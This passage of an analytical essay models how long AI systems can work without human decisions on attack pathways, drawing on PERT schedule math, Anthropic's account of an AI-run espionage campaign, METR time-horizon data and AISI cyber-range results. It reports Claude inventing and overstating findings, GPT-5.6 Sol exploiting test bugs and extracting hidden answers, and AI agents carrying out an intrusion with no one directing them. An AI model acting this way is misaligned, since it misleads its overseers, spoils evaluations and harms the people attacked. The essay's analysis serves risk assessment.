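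Fulkerson (1962), in *Expected Critical Path Lengths in PERT Networks*, offered a partial correction: a method whose estimate is still on the low side, but is never worse than PERT's and is usually much closer to the true average. MacCrimmon and Ryavec (1964), in *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions*, examined the size and direction of the errors that PERT's assumptions introduce in single tasks and in whole networks. A review by Sullivan and Hayya (1978), *Alternatives to PERT for stochastic network analysis*, cites their finding that errors in estimated averages could reach 33% in extreme cases but would be less than 5% or 10% in realistic ones. Those percentages seem to refer to single tasks, so they don't show that errors are small in a network with many merging branches.

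The error is worst when parallel branches have similar average lengths and vary a lot. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* found this in a project whose manager would have thought the chances of finishing on time were very good when they were very poor. Crashing tends to create these conditions, because a planner shortens the longest chain until a second one matches it, then shortens both until they match a third, leaving many chains of nearly equal length. The schedule with the shortest planned duration may therefore be the most likely to run late.

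If each of the 14 purchases has a 90% chance of arriving within 72 weeks, independently of the others, the chance that all of them arrive on time is only about 23%. Auditors find the same pattern in legitimate projects. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* describes a US Coast Guard ship whose preliminary delivery had 57 tasks leading directly into it. If each task had a 99% chance of being on time, the chance that all 57 would be on time is about 56%.

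These calculations assume that delays are independent, which may not be true of a covert project. If a single embargo could hold up both branches in the earlier example, they are either both quick or both slow, and the average finish is 6 weeks again. The error disappears, but there is still a 50% chance of taking 8 weeks. A realistic range of dates requires modeling the shared causes of delay as well as the tasks.

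The usual remedy is to simulate the schedule many times. In each run, a computer draws a random duration for every task and finds the longest path. The runs give a range of finish dates and a criticality index for each task, which is the share of runs in which the task was on the longest path. In the two-branch example, neither branch should be called the critical path, because both have an index of 75%. Each ties for longest half the time and is longer on its own a quarter of the time.

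### What the nuclear schedule leaves out

The 338-week estimate is probably too short for other reasons too. Harney and colleagues assume that the state manages the project as efficiently as possible, and acknowledge that a less capable manager would take longer. They also assume that every task succeeds. The network never returns to an earlier step, so it leaves out failed tests and faulty parts that have to be remade. If each attempt at the final 68 weeks of work had a 50% chance of failing, and the state discovered a failure only at the end and had to repeat all of that work, the stage would take 136 weeks on average and the 260-week project would take 328.

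Other errors could make the estimated schedule too long or too short. The task durations are engineering estimates, based partly on the quantities and equipment the project would need, and no real project has tested the schedule as a whole. A state might also find a quicker route than the three in the model, or skip a task the authors thought necessary.

The schedule is even less useful for judging whether an AI system could do the work. A 24-week task might be a delivery, a construction job or a design problem. AI might not speed up the delivery at all, and it might cut the design work to a few days or fail at it completely. To find out, an analyst would need to separate the thinking in each task from the waiting and physical labour, then test AI systems on the thinking. Elapsed weeks don't show that breakdown, and a critical task may include very little that an AI system could do.

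## How long AI worked between human decisions in a 2025 espionage campaign

A real attack in which AI did most of the work gives some evidence of how long an AI system would have to work alone, which the nuclear schedule doesn't show. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's Claude models write and run software. It targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

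Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical (hands-on) work of the intrusions and that people supplied 10–20% of the total effort. In a summary released with the report, Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. "Campaign" seems to mean the attack on a single target, since the operators began each one by entering a target. Thirty complete attacks would then have needed 120 to 180 decisions, though the real number was probably lower because most of the attacks failed.

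### Two timed examples

The report includes two examples with times for both the AI and the human operator.

| Example | AI running time | Human time | When the human decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and using a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | Partway through |
| Extracting and sorting data | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | At the end |

In the first example, the operator approved the attack after Claude had found and tested a weakness but before Claude used it, so the 1–4 hours include two stretches of AI work. If approval came 3 hours into a 4-hour run, the longest stretch was 3 hours. In the second example, the operator reviewed the results only at the end, so Claude apparently worked for the whole 2–6 hours with no human input. An unaided stretch is a run of work between points where a human can step in, and the longest one for which Anthropic gives a time is therefore 6 hours.

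The campaign lasted much longer than the 6-hour stretch. Claude kept track of its progress across sessions spanning several days, so the operators could resume an attack without reconstructing what it had already done. An attack that ran from 9 a.m. on Monday to 6 p.m. on Thursday, for example, would take 81 elapsed hours, more than 13 times as long as that stretch. An analyst who asked whether an AI system could work alone for 81 hours would be testing for far more than such an attack required.

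Much of that elapsed time was probably idle. According to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, usage logs showed that the group mostly operated from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. and took weekends off. At nine hours a day, the Monday-to-Thursday attack would include only 36 working hours. The logs are also a rough check on the timed examples, because they would show if the operators had often left Claude running alone overnight. Stretches of much more than nine hours were therefore probably rare.

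The 80–90% figure doesn't show how long the AI worked between human decisions. Suppose an attack takes 40 hours of work and AI does 36 of them, or 90%. If people do their 4 hours at the start, the AI has to work alone for 36 hours, but if they step in after every 6 hours of AI work, it never has to work alone for more than 6. We can learn a little more from the number of decisions. Six decisions divide an attack into at most seven stretches of AI work, so if no stretch lasted more than 6 hours, the AI ran for at most 42 hours on one target.

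### What the hours measure

The times in both examples are AI running times, so they can't be compared directly with a time horizon, which uses human working time. If Claude worked three times as fast as a skilled person, 2–6 hours of its work would be 6–18 hours of theirs. But Claude may have spent some of that time waiting for ordinary security software to finish, and a person would have waited just as long. Claude also divided work among several copies of itself, so these times may include tasks that ran in parallel. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the work would have taken a team of about ten people, but he didn't say for how long, so his estimate can't be converted into working hours.

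Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) made the same distinction in a study of ordinary Claude Code use. It examined turns, each of which runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. METR had estimated a 50% horizon of nearly 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but Anthropic warned against comparing that figure directly with the length of a turn.

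The 2–6 hours in the espionage example are far longer than almost any ordinary turn, but the comparison is loose because one unaided stretch may have contained many turns. GTG-1002 had built a software framework that assigned Claude tasks, tracked progress and moved the attack from one phase to the next. This framework could presumably start a new turn without waiting for a person.

This framework also makes the AI system look more independent than it was. Klein said that building it was the hardest part of the operation and took a lot of human work. The operators had already decided much of what should happen between checkpoints, so the stretches show what Claude could do within a structure that people had designed. The summed time should also include the work of building the framework. If that took 600 hours (an invented figure), it would add 20 hours per target across 30 targets, but all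 600 hours to an attack on one target.

Attacking many targets at once adds to the total work without lengthening the time the AI works between human decisions. If all 30 targets had needed the 6-hour data task, Claude would have run for 180 hours in total, but never for more than 6 hours between decisions. Reviewing the results at 20 minutes each would have taken 10 hours of human time. One operator could keep about 19 such tasks going, because there is time for 18 other reviews during each 6-hour run. With more tasks than that, the operator's review time would become the bottleneck.

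Anthropic doesn't say how many attacks the two examples represent, or whether the ranges reflect different targets or its own uncertainty. It also doesn't give times for the failed attacks. If "a handful" means five, and each of the 30 targets took 6 hours of AI work, the campaign used 36 hours of running time per success. Some attacks may have failed because Anthropic banned the group's accounts, so the failures aren't a reliable measure of how often the AI system failed.

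### Authorising and repairing

If people only authorise the attack to continue, the AI system might have managed just as well without them, and the observed stretches of work between human decisions may be much shorter than those it could manage. But if people fix mistakes that would otherwise have made the attack fail, the system probably couldn't have gone much further alone.

Most of the human decisions in Anthropic's report seem to be authorisations. Operators approved the move from studying a target to attacking it, approved the use of stolen credentials, and decided which data to take and keep. A state-backed group has good reason to keep control of these decisions even if its AI system could make them, because a careless move could expose the whole operation.

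There are also signs that the human operators corrected Claude's work. CyberScoop counted at least four steps in Anthropic's diagram of the attack where a person checked Claude's output or sent Claude back to do more work. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* repeats examples of human input that the Wall Street Journal had reported, including "yes, continue", "don't continue" and "are you sure?" The first two could be pure authorisation, but an operator who asks whether Claude is sure has probably noticed something wrong.

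In ordinary use, people often do more than approve an AI's next step. Anthropic's study of Claude Code used Claude to classify 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 human interruptions. Claude stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21%, and to ask for approval in 11%. When people interrupted, they did so most often to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%). These people were mostly writing software, so the percentages may not apply to an espionage group, but they give analysts a reason not to assume that every checkpoint is a formality.

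Other data from the same study suggest that people sometimes intervene more than necessary. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than users gave them. However, better models could also explain both changes, because a model that makes fewer mistakes needs fewer corrections.

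Researchers can test directly whether an attack needs people by simulating it without human help and seeing whether it still succeeds. The GTG-1002 record shows that an attack could succeed with Claude working unaided for a few hours at a time, but not whether people were necessary or whether Claude could have continued for a day.

### The cost of checking

Claude often overstated what it had found and occasionally made things up. It claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Anthropic says the operators therefore had to carefully check every result it claimed, and calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

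A checkpoint helps only if the person there can tell good output from bad. Suppose an attack has five stretches, each with 4 hours of AI work followed by a 15-minute check. Each result has a 30% chance of being wrong, and the AI system repeats the stretch if the person rejects the result. If the person catches a share d of the wrong results and never rejects a correct one, each attempt has a 0.3d probability of leading to a repeat. The expected time per stretch is then 4.25/(1 − 0.3d) hours, and a result that passes the check is correct with probability 0.7/(1 − 0.3d).

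| Wrong results caught | Chance that all five accepted results are correct | Expected total time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 21.3 |
| 50% | 38% | 25.0 |
| 80% | 66% | 28.0 |
| All | 100% | 30.4 |

These figures assume that errors are independent and that the person never rejects a correct result. In the first row, the person spends 75 minutes on checks that change nothing. A mistake in the first stretch can carry through to the end, so the attack is effectively one unaided stretch of 20 hours. The checker's skill therefore matters, since a trained intruder may spot an implausible finding that a beginner would accept.

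Checking time also belongs in the total. If each check in the example took 2 hours instead of 15 minutes, and the person caught every mistake, the expected total would rise from 30.4 hours to 42.9, and human labour from 1.8 hours to 14.3. The attacker might still save labour compared with doing everything by hand, but much less than you would expect from the running times.

Some of Claude's mistakes would have been easy to catch, since an operator can try a password and see within seconds whether it works. Deciding whether a document is really secret takes more knowledge, and noticing that Claude has missed something important may require repeating much of the search. A person probably could not do all of that for up to 6 hours of AI work in 5–20 minutes. The times in the examples probably cover reading a summary and giving approval, with some of the validation done elsewhere.

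### Criticism of the evidence

Security researchers soon complained that outsiders could verify very little of Anthropic's report, and The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* collected several of their complaints. The report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help other organisations recognise the same attacker. In the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, academics noted that defenders couldn't tell whether the group had attacked them too.

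Klein replied in CyberScoop that Anthropic had given indicators to technology companies, research labs and others it had information-sharing agreements with, but didn't want to release them publicly. This answers part of the complaint, since some defenders could use the indicators to look for the group. It does little to support the timings, because indicators can help show whom a group attacked but not how long Claude worked between decisions.

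Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, raised objections more relevant to the timings. She credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks, but said that outsiders still didn't know how often people had to intervene, how reliable Claude's output was or which tasks standard tools could have done anyway. If Claude spent much of its time running existing software, Anthropic's 80–90% estimate of AI's share includes some work that attackers had already automated.

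The 80–90% figure is the AI system's share of the work. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, questioned how attackers could get so much cooperation from the models when other people couldn't. But the figure doesn't measure how often Claude complied with requests or how often its attempts succeeded.

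Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude. If an operator spent an hour testing a result in another program, Anthropic's records might contain only a gap before the next instruction. The human times in the examples could therefore be too low, and a stretch that looks unaided may have included help. The day after publication, Anthropic also corrected its claim that Claude made "thousands of requests per second" at the peak to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

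Anthropic volunteered that Claude invented results and that most of the attacks didn't lead to a confirmed intrusion, so the report doesn't only promote Claude's abilities. It is plausible that Claude worked for hours between short human reviews, but we have only Anthropic's word for the exact times and percentages.

### Later attacks

Anthropic's next set of cases, described in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), includes both shorter attacks and longer periods of AI work. The company disrupted these operations between December 2025 and August 2026. Some breaches took only two or three hours. In one theft, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting access data from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Another attacker targeted roughly 30 AI companies in about four days.

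A three-hour breach would fit inside the six-hour stretch from 2025, so the attacker may not need a checkpoint at all. But the three hours may leave out earlier work. One of these breaches began with an access token the attacker had already stolen, and the time spent getting it belongs in the pathway too.

The 34-hour theft is harder to interpret. Anthropic doesn't rule out that someone looked at the results during that time, so 34 hours is an upper limit on the longest stretch between human decisions. The work was also repetitive. If the agents dealt with the organisations one after another, they spent an average of 51 minutes or less on each. By METR's definition of a task, this could be 40 short tasks instead of one long one. The attacks on 30 AI companies raise the same issue, since the attacker repeated one working method with small changes. Four days divided by 30 is just over 3 hours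 per company.

Anthropic says the most autonomous operations ran for hours or days with minimal human input. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. More autonomy didn't always mean more harm, since several of the most serious breaches came from operations in which a person directed every step. These cases can't establish a trend in how long AI works unaided, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and new and didn't time them consistently.

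An analyst can't assume that an attack will have human checkpoints, and this is the most important change for the measure. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that AI agents at the company had carried out an intrusion over several days that July with no human directing it.

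## Whether human hours predict AI success in METR's data

When no human steps in, an analyst needs to know how likely an AI system is to finish a long run of work. An analyst who looks up a pathway's total step time on METR's curve assumes that 20 hours of separate steps are as hard for the system as one 20-hour task. That is true only if the system fails in a particular way.

### The time-horizon curve

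METR calculates a task's human time as the geometric mean of successful attempts only. On the longer tasks, the people Kwa and colleagues timed succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts. A 10-hour task is therefore one that takes a skilled person 10 hours if they succeed.

METR scores each AI attempt as a success or a failure and fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human time, which is equivalent to

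S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b).

S(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a human t hours, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, (t/h)^b is 1, so S is one half. The odds of failure are (t/h)^b, so each doubling of human time multiplies them by 2^b, whether from 1 hour to 2 or from 8 hours to 16.

The value of b also determines the 80% horizon, where (t/h)^b equals ¼. The 50% horizon is 4 times as long as the 80% horizon when b = 1, and about 5.7 times as long when b = 0.8. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) refitted METR's public data and found b to be about 0.8 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and about 0.6 for the later Claude Opus 4.6.

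### How much the hours explain

Across METR's software tasks, human time predicts AI success well on average. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for 83% of the variation in success rates averaged across models. But they found that tasks that took humans the same time varied widely in difficulty for AI systems. They scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or a changing environment, and found that among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones.

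The relationship is also weaker for some task lengths than for others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks, fitting a flexible curve between human time and difficulty. Difficulty barely changed between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The flexible curves predicted results on unseen tasks better than a straight logarithmic fit, although the curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems.

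Ten 3-minute steps add up to 30 minutes, but in this flat region each step is almost as hard for an AI system as a single 30-minute task. For a pathway made of such short steps, an analyst therefore learns more from the number of steps than from their total length.

Human time may predict AI success much less well outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that human time correlated only weakly with AI success at understanding videos, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same across a broad range of job tasks. Human hours may therefore be weak predictors of AI success at pathway steps such as persuading an insider or repairing equipment.

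Even within AI research, the kind of work can matter more than its length. According to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's agents complete 46% of its research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours and 35% of those that would take 4 to 8, a drop of 11 percentage points when the length doubles. By type of work, success ranges from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, a difference of 54 points. The types may also differ in length, and OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand to agents as the models improved. Even with these caveats, a step's length alone leaves out much of what an analyst needs to predict whether AI can complete it.

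### Where the measurements run out

METR's horizon estimates are least certain at the lengths that matter most for a long pathway. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours". Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing The Decoder, gives a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours and explains that only 5 of the 228 tasks take humans 16 hours or longer. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a similar problem a few months earlier with Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimate was about 12 hours with an interval of 5 to 66. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had too few failures on long tasks to set an upper limit.

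Cheating makes the estimates even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden strategies. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. They are ambiguous evidence of whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, because breaking into a test environment is a relevant skill but doesn't show that the model could have done the task.

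The November update by Kinniment and colleagues gives longer horizons. Faisal (2026), relying partly on The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, well above the old 16-hour limit. But the human times for the added tasks are at least partly estimates.

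### When the total is enough

The summed time predicts success if an AI system's hazard rate is constant. The hazard rate is the chance of a task-ending error per unit of task length, given that none has happened yet. With a constant rate, the system has a half-life of h hours, measured in human time. It has a 50% chance of getting through h hours of work and a 2^(−t/h) chance of getting through t hours.

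Suppose a pathway has steps of t₁ and t₂ hours, and the system's failures on them are independent. The chance of completing both is

2^(−t₁/h) × 2^(−t₂/h) = 2^(−(t₁ + t₂)/h).

The same holds for any number of steps, so only the total matters. The six steps in the earlier pathway take a total of 30 hours. A system with a 12-hour horizon would complete the pathway about 18% of the time (2^(−30/12)). Using the 24-hour critical path would give 25%, which is too high, because step C has to succeed even though it runs alongside step B.

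*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed this model for METR's data. One reason to expect it is that long tasks may consist of many small subtasks, and failing any one of them can ruin the whole attempt. Under this model, a system with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

Even if the hazard is constant within each step, simply adding the hours fails when the system is better at some kinds of work than others. Each step's hours must first be divided by the system's horizon for that kind of work. Suppose 18 hours of a pathway are coding, for which the system has a 16-hour horizon, and 2 hours are work for which its horizon is 1 hour. The exponent is 18/16 + 2/1 = 3.125, so the 2 hours reduce the chance of success more than the other 18 do. The chance of success is about 11%, compared with 42% if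 the system had a 16-hour horizon for all 20 hours.

Ord's evidence was suggestive. He drew constant-hazard curves over METR's results for six AI agents and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, with one adjustable number instead of two, but he didn't formally compare them. Under a constant hazard, an 80% horizon should be 0.32 times as long as a 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

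The model fitted people less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would then imply a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the curve might combine people of different ability.

### The case against a constant hazard

Hamilton (2026) tested the idea with the Weibull curve, a more flexible curve from survival analysis, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model and mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones. The estimate for people was about 0.37.

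This led Ord to withdraw the constant-hazard hypothesis in February, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He was persuaded because every model's k was significantly below 1. A better fit alone wouldn't have been enough, since a more flexible curve always fits at least as well. He was still puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, which had a long 50% horizon but an unremarkable 80% one. A low k would explain this, but its k was similar to other models'.

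METR's curve also has a falling hazard whenever b is 1 or less. It then predicts lower success on short tasks and higher success on long ones than a constant-hazard model with the same 50% horizon. If h is 16 hours and b is 0.8, the predicted success rate is 90% at 1 hour and 25% at 64 hours, compared with 96% and 6% under a constant hazard.

Hamilton couldn't show that the Weibull curve was better than METR's. Each curve fitted better for seven AI models, and his combined analysis slightly favoured METR's. The curves differ most where success is nearly certain. Ord notes that the 99% horizon is about a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's. This part of the curve matters for a pathway of many short steps, because a hundred independent steps have an even chance of all succeeding only if each one succeeds about 99.3% of the time.

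### Twenty hours, divided three ways

The choice of curve matters even for a fairly short pathway. Suppose a pathway takes 20 hours of human work and an AI system has a horizon of h = 16 hours with b = 0.8. An analyst could treat the pathway as a single task, as four 5-hour steps or as twenty 1-hour steps. For separate steps, the analyst reads each step's chance of success off the curve and multiplies these chances together, assuming the steps are independent.

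A 5-hour step succeeds 72% of the time and a 1-hour step 90%. The steps in this table are invented for illustration, and the table is not a forecast for any real pathway.

| How the analyst divides the 20 hours | METR's curve | Constant hazard | METR's curve, one independent retry per piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 20-hour task | 46% | 42% | 70% |
| Four 5-hour steps | 26% | 42% | 72% |
| Twenty 1-hour steps | 13% | 42% | 82% |

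Without retries, METR's curve gives chances from 13% to 46% for the same 20 hours, while the constant-hazard model always gives 42%. The gap would be wider for a system with a flatter curve. With b = 0.6, close to Zhao's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, the chances are 47%, 20% and 3%.

A longer horizon raises all the figures, but they still disagree. With h = 40 hours, roughly the working week in the November reports, and b back at 0.8, the figures are 64%, 50% and 36%. The horizon is also uncertain. The interval for Mythos Preview, 8.5 to 55 hours, would put success on the single 20-hour task anywhere between 34% and 69%, and on the twenty 1-hour steps between 4% and 45%.

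Giving the system a second, independent try at each piece reverses the order. The twenty short steps become the easiest version, because a failure then wastes only 1 hour of work instead of 20. They would also be easiest with a constant hazard, where the chances of success would be 66% for one task, 86% for four steps and 96% for twenty. With retries, then, even Ord's original model makes success depend on more than the total time. These calculations also assume that someone, or the system itself, notices each failure before the next step begins.

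### Why a second try often repeats the first

In METR's data, repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian grouped the runs by AI system and task. If every task of a given length were equally hard and the runs were independent, about 60% of the groups would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. This can happen without the runs influencing one another, because a task may be easy or hard for a system in a way that its length doesn't show.

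The GPT-5 results described earlier give a rough size for the effect. Of the tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always solved a third, never solved a third and sometimes solved the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the variable third, two runs would both succeed on 1/3 + (1/3 × 1/4), or 42%, of the tasks. That share would be 25% with no correlation between runs and 50% with perfect correlation. The 42% figure is two-thirds of the way between them, so the correlation is about 0.67.

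If the outcomes of two tries at a piece have a correlation of r, the second try raises the chance of at least one success from S to S + (1 − r) × S × (1 − S). Applying r = 0.67 to every piece of the 20-hour example gives these figures.

| How the analyst divides the 20 hours | No retry | One correlated retry | One independent retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 20-hour task | 46% | 54% | 70% |
| Four 5-hour steps | 26% | 38% | 72% |
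| Twenty 1-hour steps | 13% | 24% | 82% |

The correlated retries still help, but far less, and the single task is again the most likely to succeed. Merlet Echavarría found the same pattern in a 2026 analysis that Zhao cites. The task length at which four runs all succeed half the time was only about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. With a curve of b = 0.8, it would be about 8 times shorter if tasks of equal length were equally hard and runs were independent.

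Switching to a different AI model for the second try may not help much either. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different models could complete, so models often fail at the same tasks. Changing the approach could work better. METR's repeated runs start afresh with the same instructions, so an attacker who gives the system a hint or a missing tool between attempts might have a considerably higher success rate than the correlated figures.

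### Falling hazards and mixed difficulty

Differences in difficulty also undermine the case that hazards fall during a task. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 4 hours for a given AI system, and half are easy, with a half-life of 64 hours. The hazard is constant within every task. Across all tasks, the system gets through the first 4 hours 73% of the time, and when it does, it gets through the next 4 hours 80% of the time. The hazard seems to fall only because the system has already failed on many of the hard tasks, so most of the remaining ones are easy.

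Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. In November 2026, Zhao proved that any curve of METR's form with b at or below 1 could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard rate, as long as the rates differ between tasks.

Zhao's more general model gives each task its own difficulty, Z, and a chance of success of exp(−Z × (t/s)^k). The exponent k describes how the hazard changes within a task. A curve with b = 0.8 is compatible with every k of 0.8 or more, so the hazard within a task could be falling, constant or rising. More data of the same kind can't settle which. Hamilton's Weibull estimates have the same limitation. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard and varied difficulty, a Weibull fit gave a k of 0.53, which looks like a steeply falling hazard.

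Mixed difficulty also explains part of the puzzle in the 20-hour example. If the hazard is constant within each task, cutting a single task into four pieces leaves the chance of success at 46%, because all four pieces are equally hard per hour. The chance drops to 26% only if the four steps are unrelated, so that each has a separate risk of being hard. An analyst therefore has to judge whether a pathway's steps draw on the same skill. Four steps of the same kind of coding are closer to the 46% case than a break-in followed by three unrelated jobs.

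Repeated runs provide some of the missing information. In Zhao's model, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed is the square of the chance for one, exp(−2Z × (t/s)^k). That is the same as the chance of succeeding once at a task 2^(1/k) times as long. With a constant hazard, doing a task twice is therefore as hard as doing one that is twice as long. If the hazard rises, it is as hard as a task less than twice as long. For a 16-hour task with h = 16 and b = 0.8, the model gives:

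| Hazard within a task | k | One run succeeds | Two runs both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.8 | 50% | 33% |
| Constant | 1 | 50% | 36% |
| Rising | 2 | 50% | 43% |

The more often two runs agree, the higher k must be. Zhao used this relationship to estimate k on METR's original set of 170 tasks and on the newer set of 228. No model's 95% interval for k lay entirely below 1 in any of the main analyses, so the repeated runs give no clear evidence of a falling hazard. On the original tasks, the intervals for all five frontier models (those with horizons of at least 100 minutes) lay entirely above 1, which suggests a rising hazard.

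The results were less consistent on the newer tasks. Only three of the five frontier models that Zhao could test in the same way had intervals entirely above 1. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten frontier models had an interval entirely above 1.

These results rest on several assumptions that METR's data can't confirm. One is that runs of a task are independent once its difficulty is fixed. A technical fault might make runs launched together fail together, which would exaggerate k, so Zhao also compared runs from different batches. The results also assume that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that METR didn't rerun tasks in a way that depends on difficulty. Finally, the estimates assume that METR's curve has the right shape.

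The assumption that matters most for pathways is that the first 5 hours of a 20-hour task are like a complete 5-hour task. Only then can k be interpreted as describing what happens during a task. METR never tests the same task at two lengths, so its data can't be used to check this. If the assumption is wrong, a k above 1 may mean only that difficulty grows faster than human time from one task to the next, not that the system becomes more likely to fail the longer it works.

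The value of k would affect how an attacker should organise the work. Suppose a system has a 46% chance of completing a particular 20-hour task, and the attacker can divide it into four equal sessions, each with a fresh start and nothing lost in between. If k is 2, the chance of success rises to 82%, because each session avoids the later hours when the system is most likely to fail. If k is 1, it stays at 46%. If k is 0.8, it falls to 36%, because the system has to go through the risky opening hours four times.

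Zhao suggests testing the same task at several lengths, with repeated runs at each. For a pathway, evaluators could run a system several times on the first 5 hours of a simulated attack, then on the first 10, and then on all 20. They could also insert a mistake at a known point and see whether the system recovers.

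## A 32-step simulated attack in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how far AI systems get in long simulated attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported results for a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours, an average of 37.5 minutes a step.

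Each run starts with the attacker already inside the network, so the 20 hours exclude the time needed to break in. The network has no active defenders or defensive tools, and the AI system isn't penalized for actions that would set off alerts in a real company. Nobody intervenes during a run, whereas people made the key decisions in the 2025 espionage campaign. If the 32 steps must be done in order, the summed time, the critical path and the longest unaided stretch are therefore all 20 hours. Since the totals are the same, an analyst only has to ask whether 20 hours predicts success.

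### How far the models got

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a later version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Model | Average steps completed (of 32) | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | no figure given | 6 of 10 |
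| GPT-5.5 | no figure given | 3 of 10 |

Ten runs give only a rough idea of a success rate. Three completions are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from about 26% to 88%. The later version of Mythos Preview is probably better than the first, but the increase from three to six completions could be luck.

AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview never finished it, and the later version finished 3 runs in 10. The first version got stuck in the parts that involve ordinary IT, so AISI cautioned that the failure didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. When a model gets stuck early in a pathway, its result may not show how well it would do on the later steps.

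Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Cooling Tower has 7 steps. If the steps were equally hard and independent, the model version that finished 30% of runs would have succeeded at each step about 84% of the time. The same version finished 60% of runs on The Last Ones, which would mean 98.4% per step. The 7-step attack was therefore harder for this model than the 32-step one. The designer of each range decides what counts as a step, so the number of steps is a poor measure of difficulty.

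### Were all 32 steps equally hard?

The constant-hazard model, applied to steps instead of hours, assumes that every step in The Last Ones has the same chance of success, p, that failures are independent, and that each step must succeed before the next can start. A run then finishes with probability p³², so 3 completions in 10 imply that p = 0.3^(1/32), or 96.3%.

A run gets through at least i steps with probability pⁱ. Adding these probabilities gives the average number of steps completed:

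p + p² + … + p³² = p(1 − p³²)/(1 − p) ≈ 18.3.

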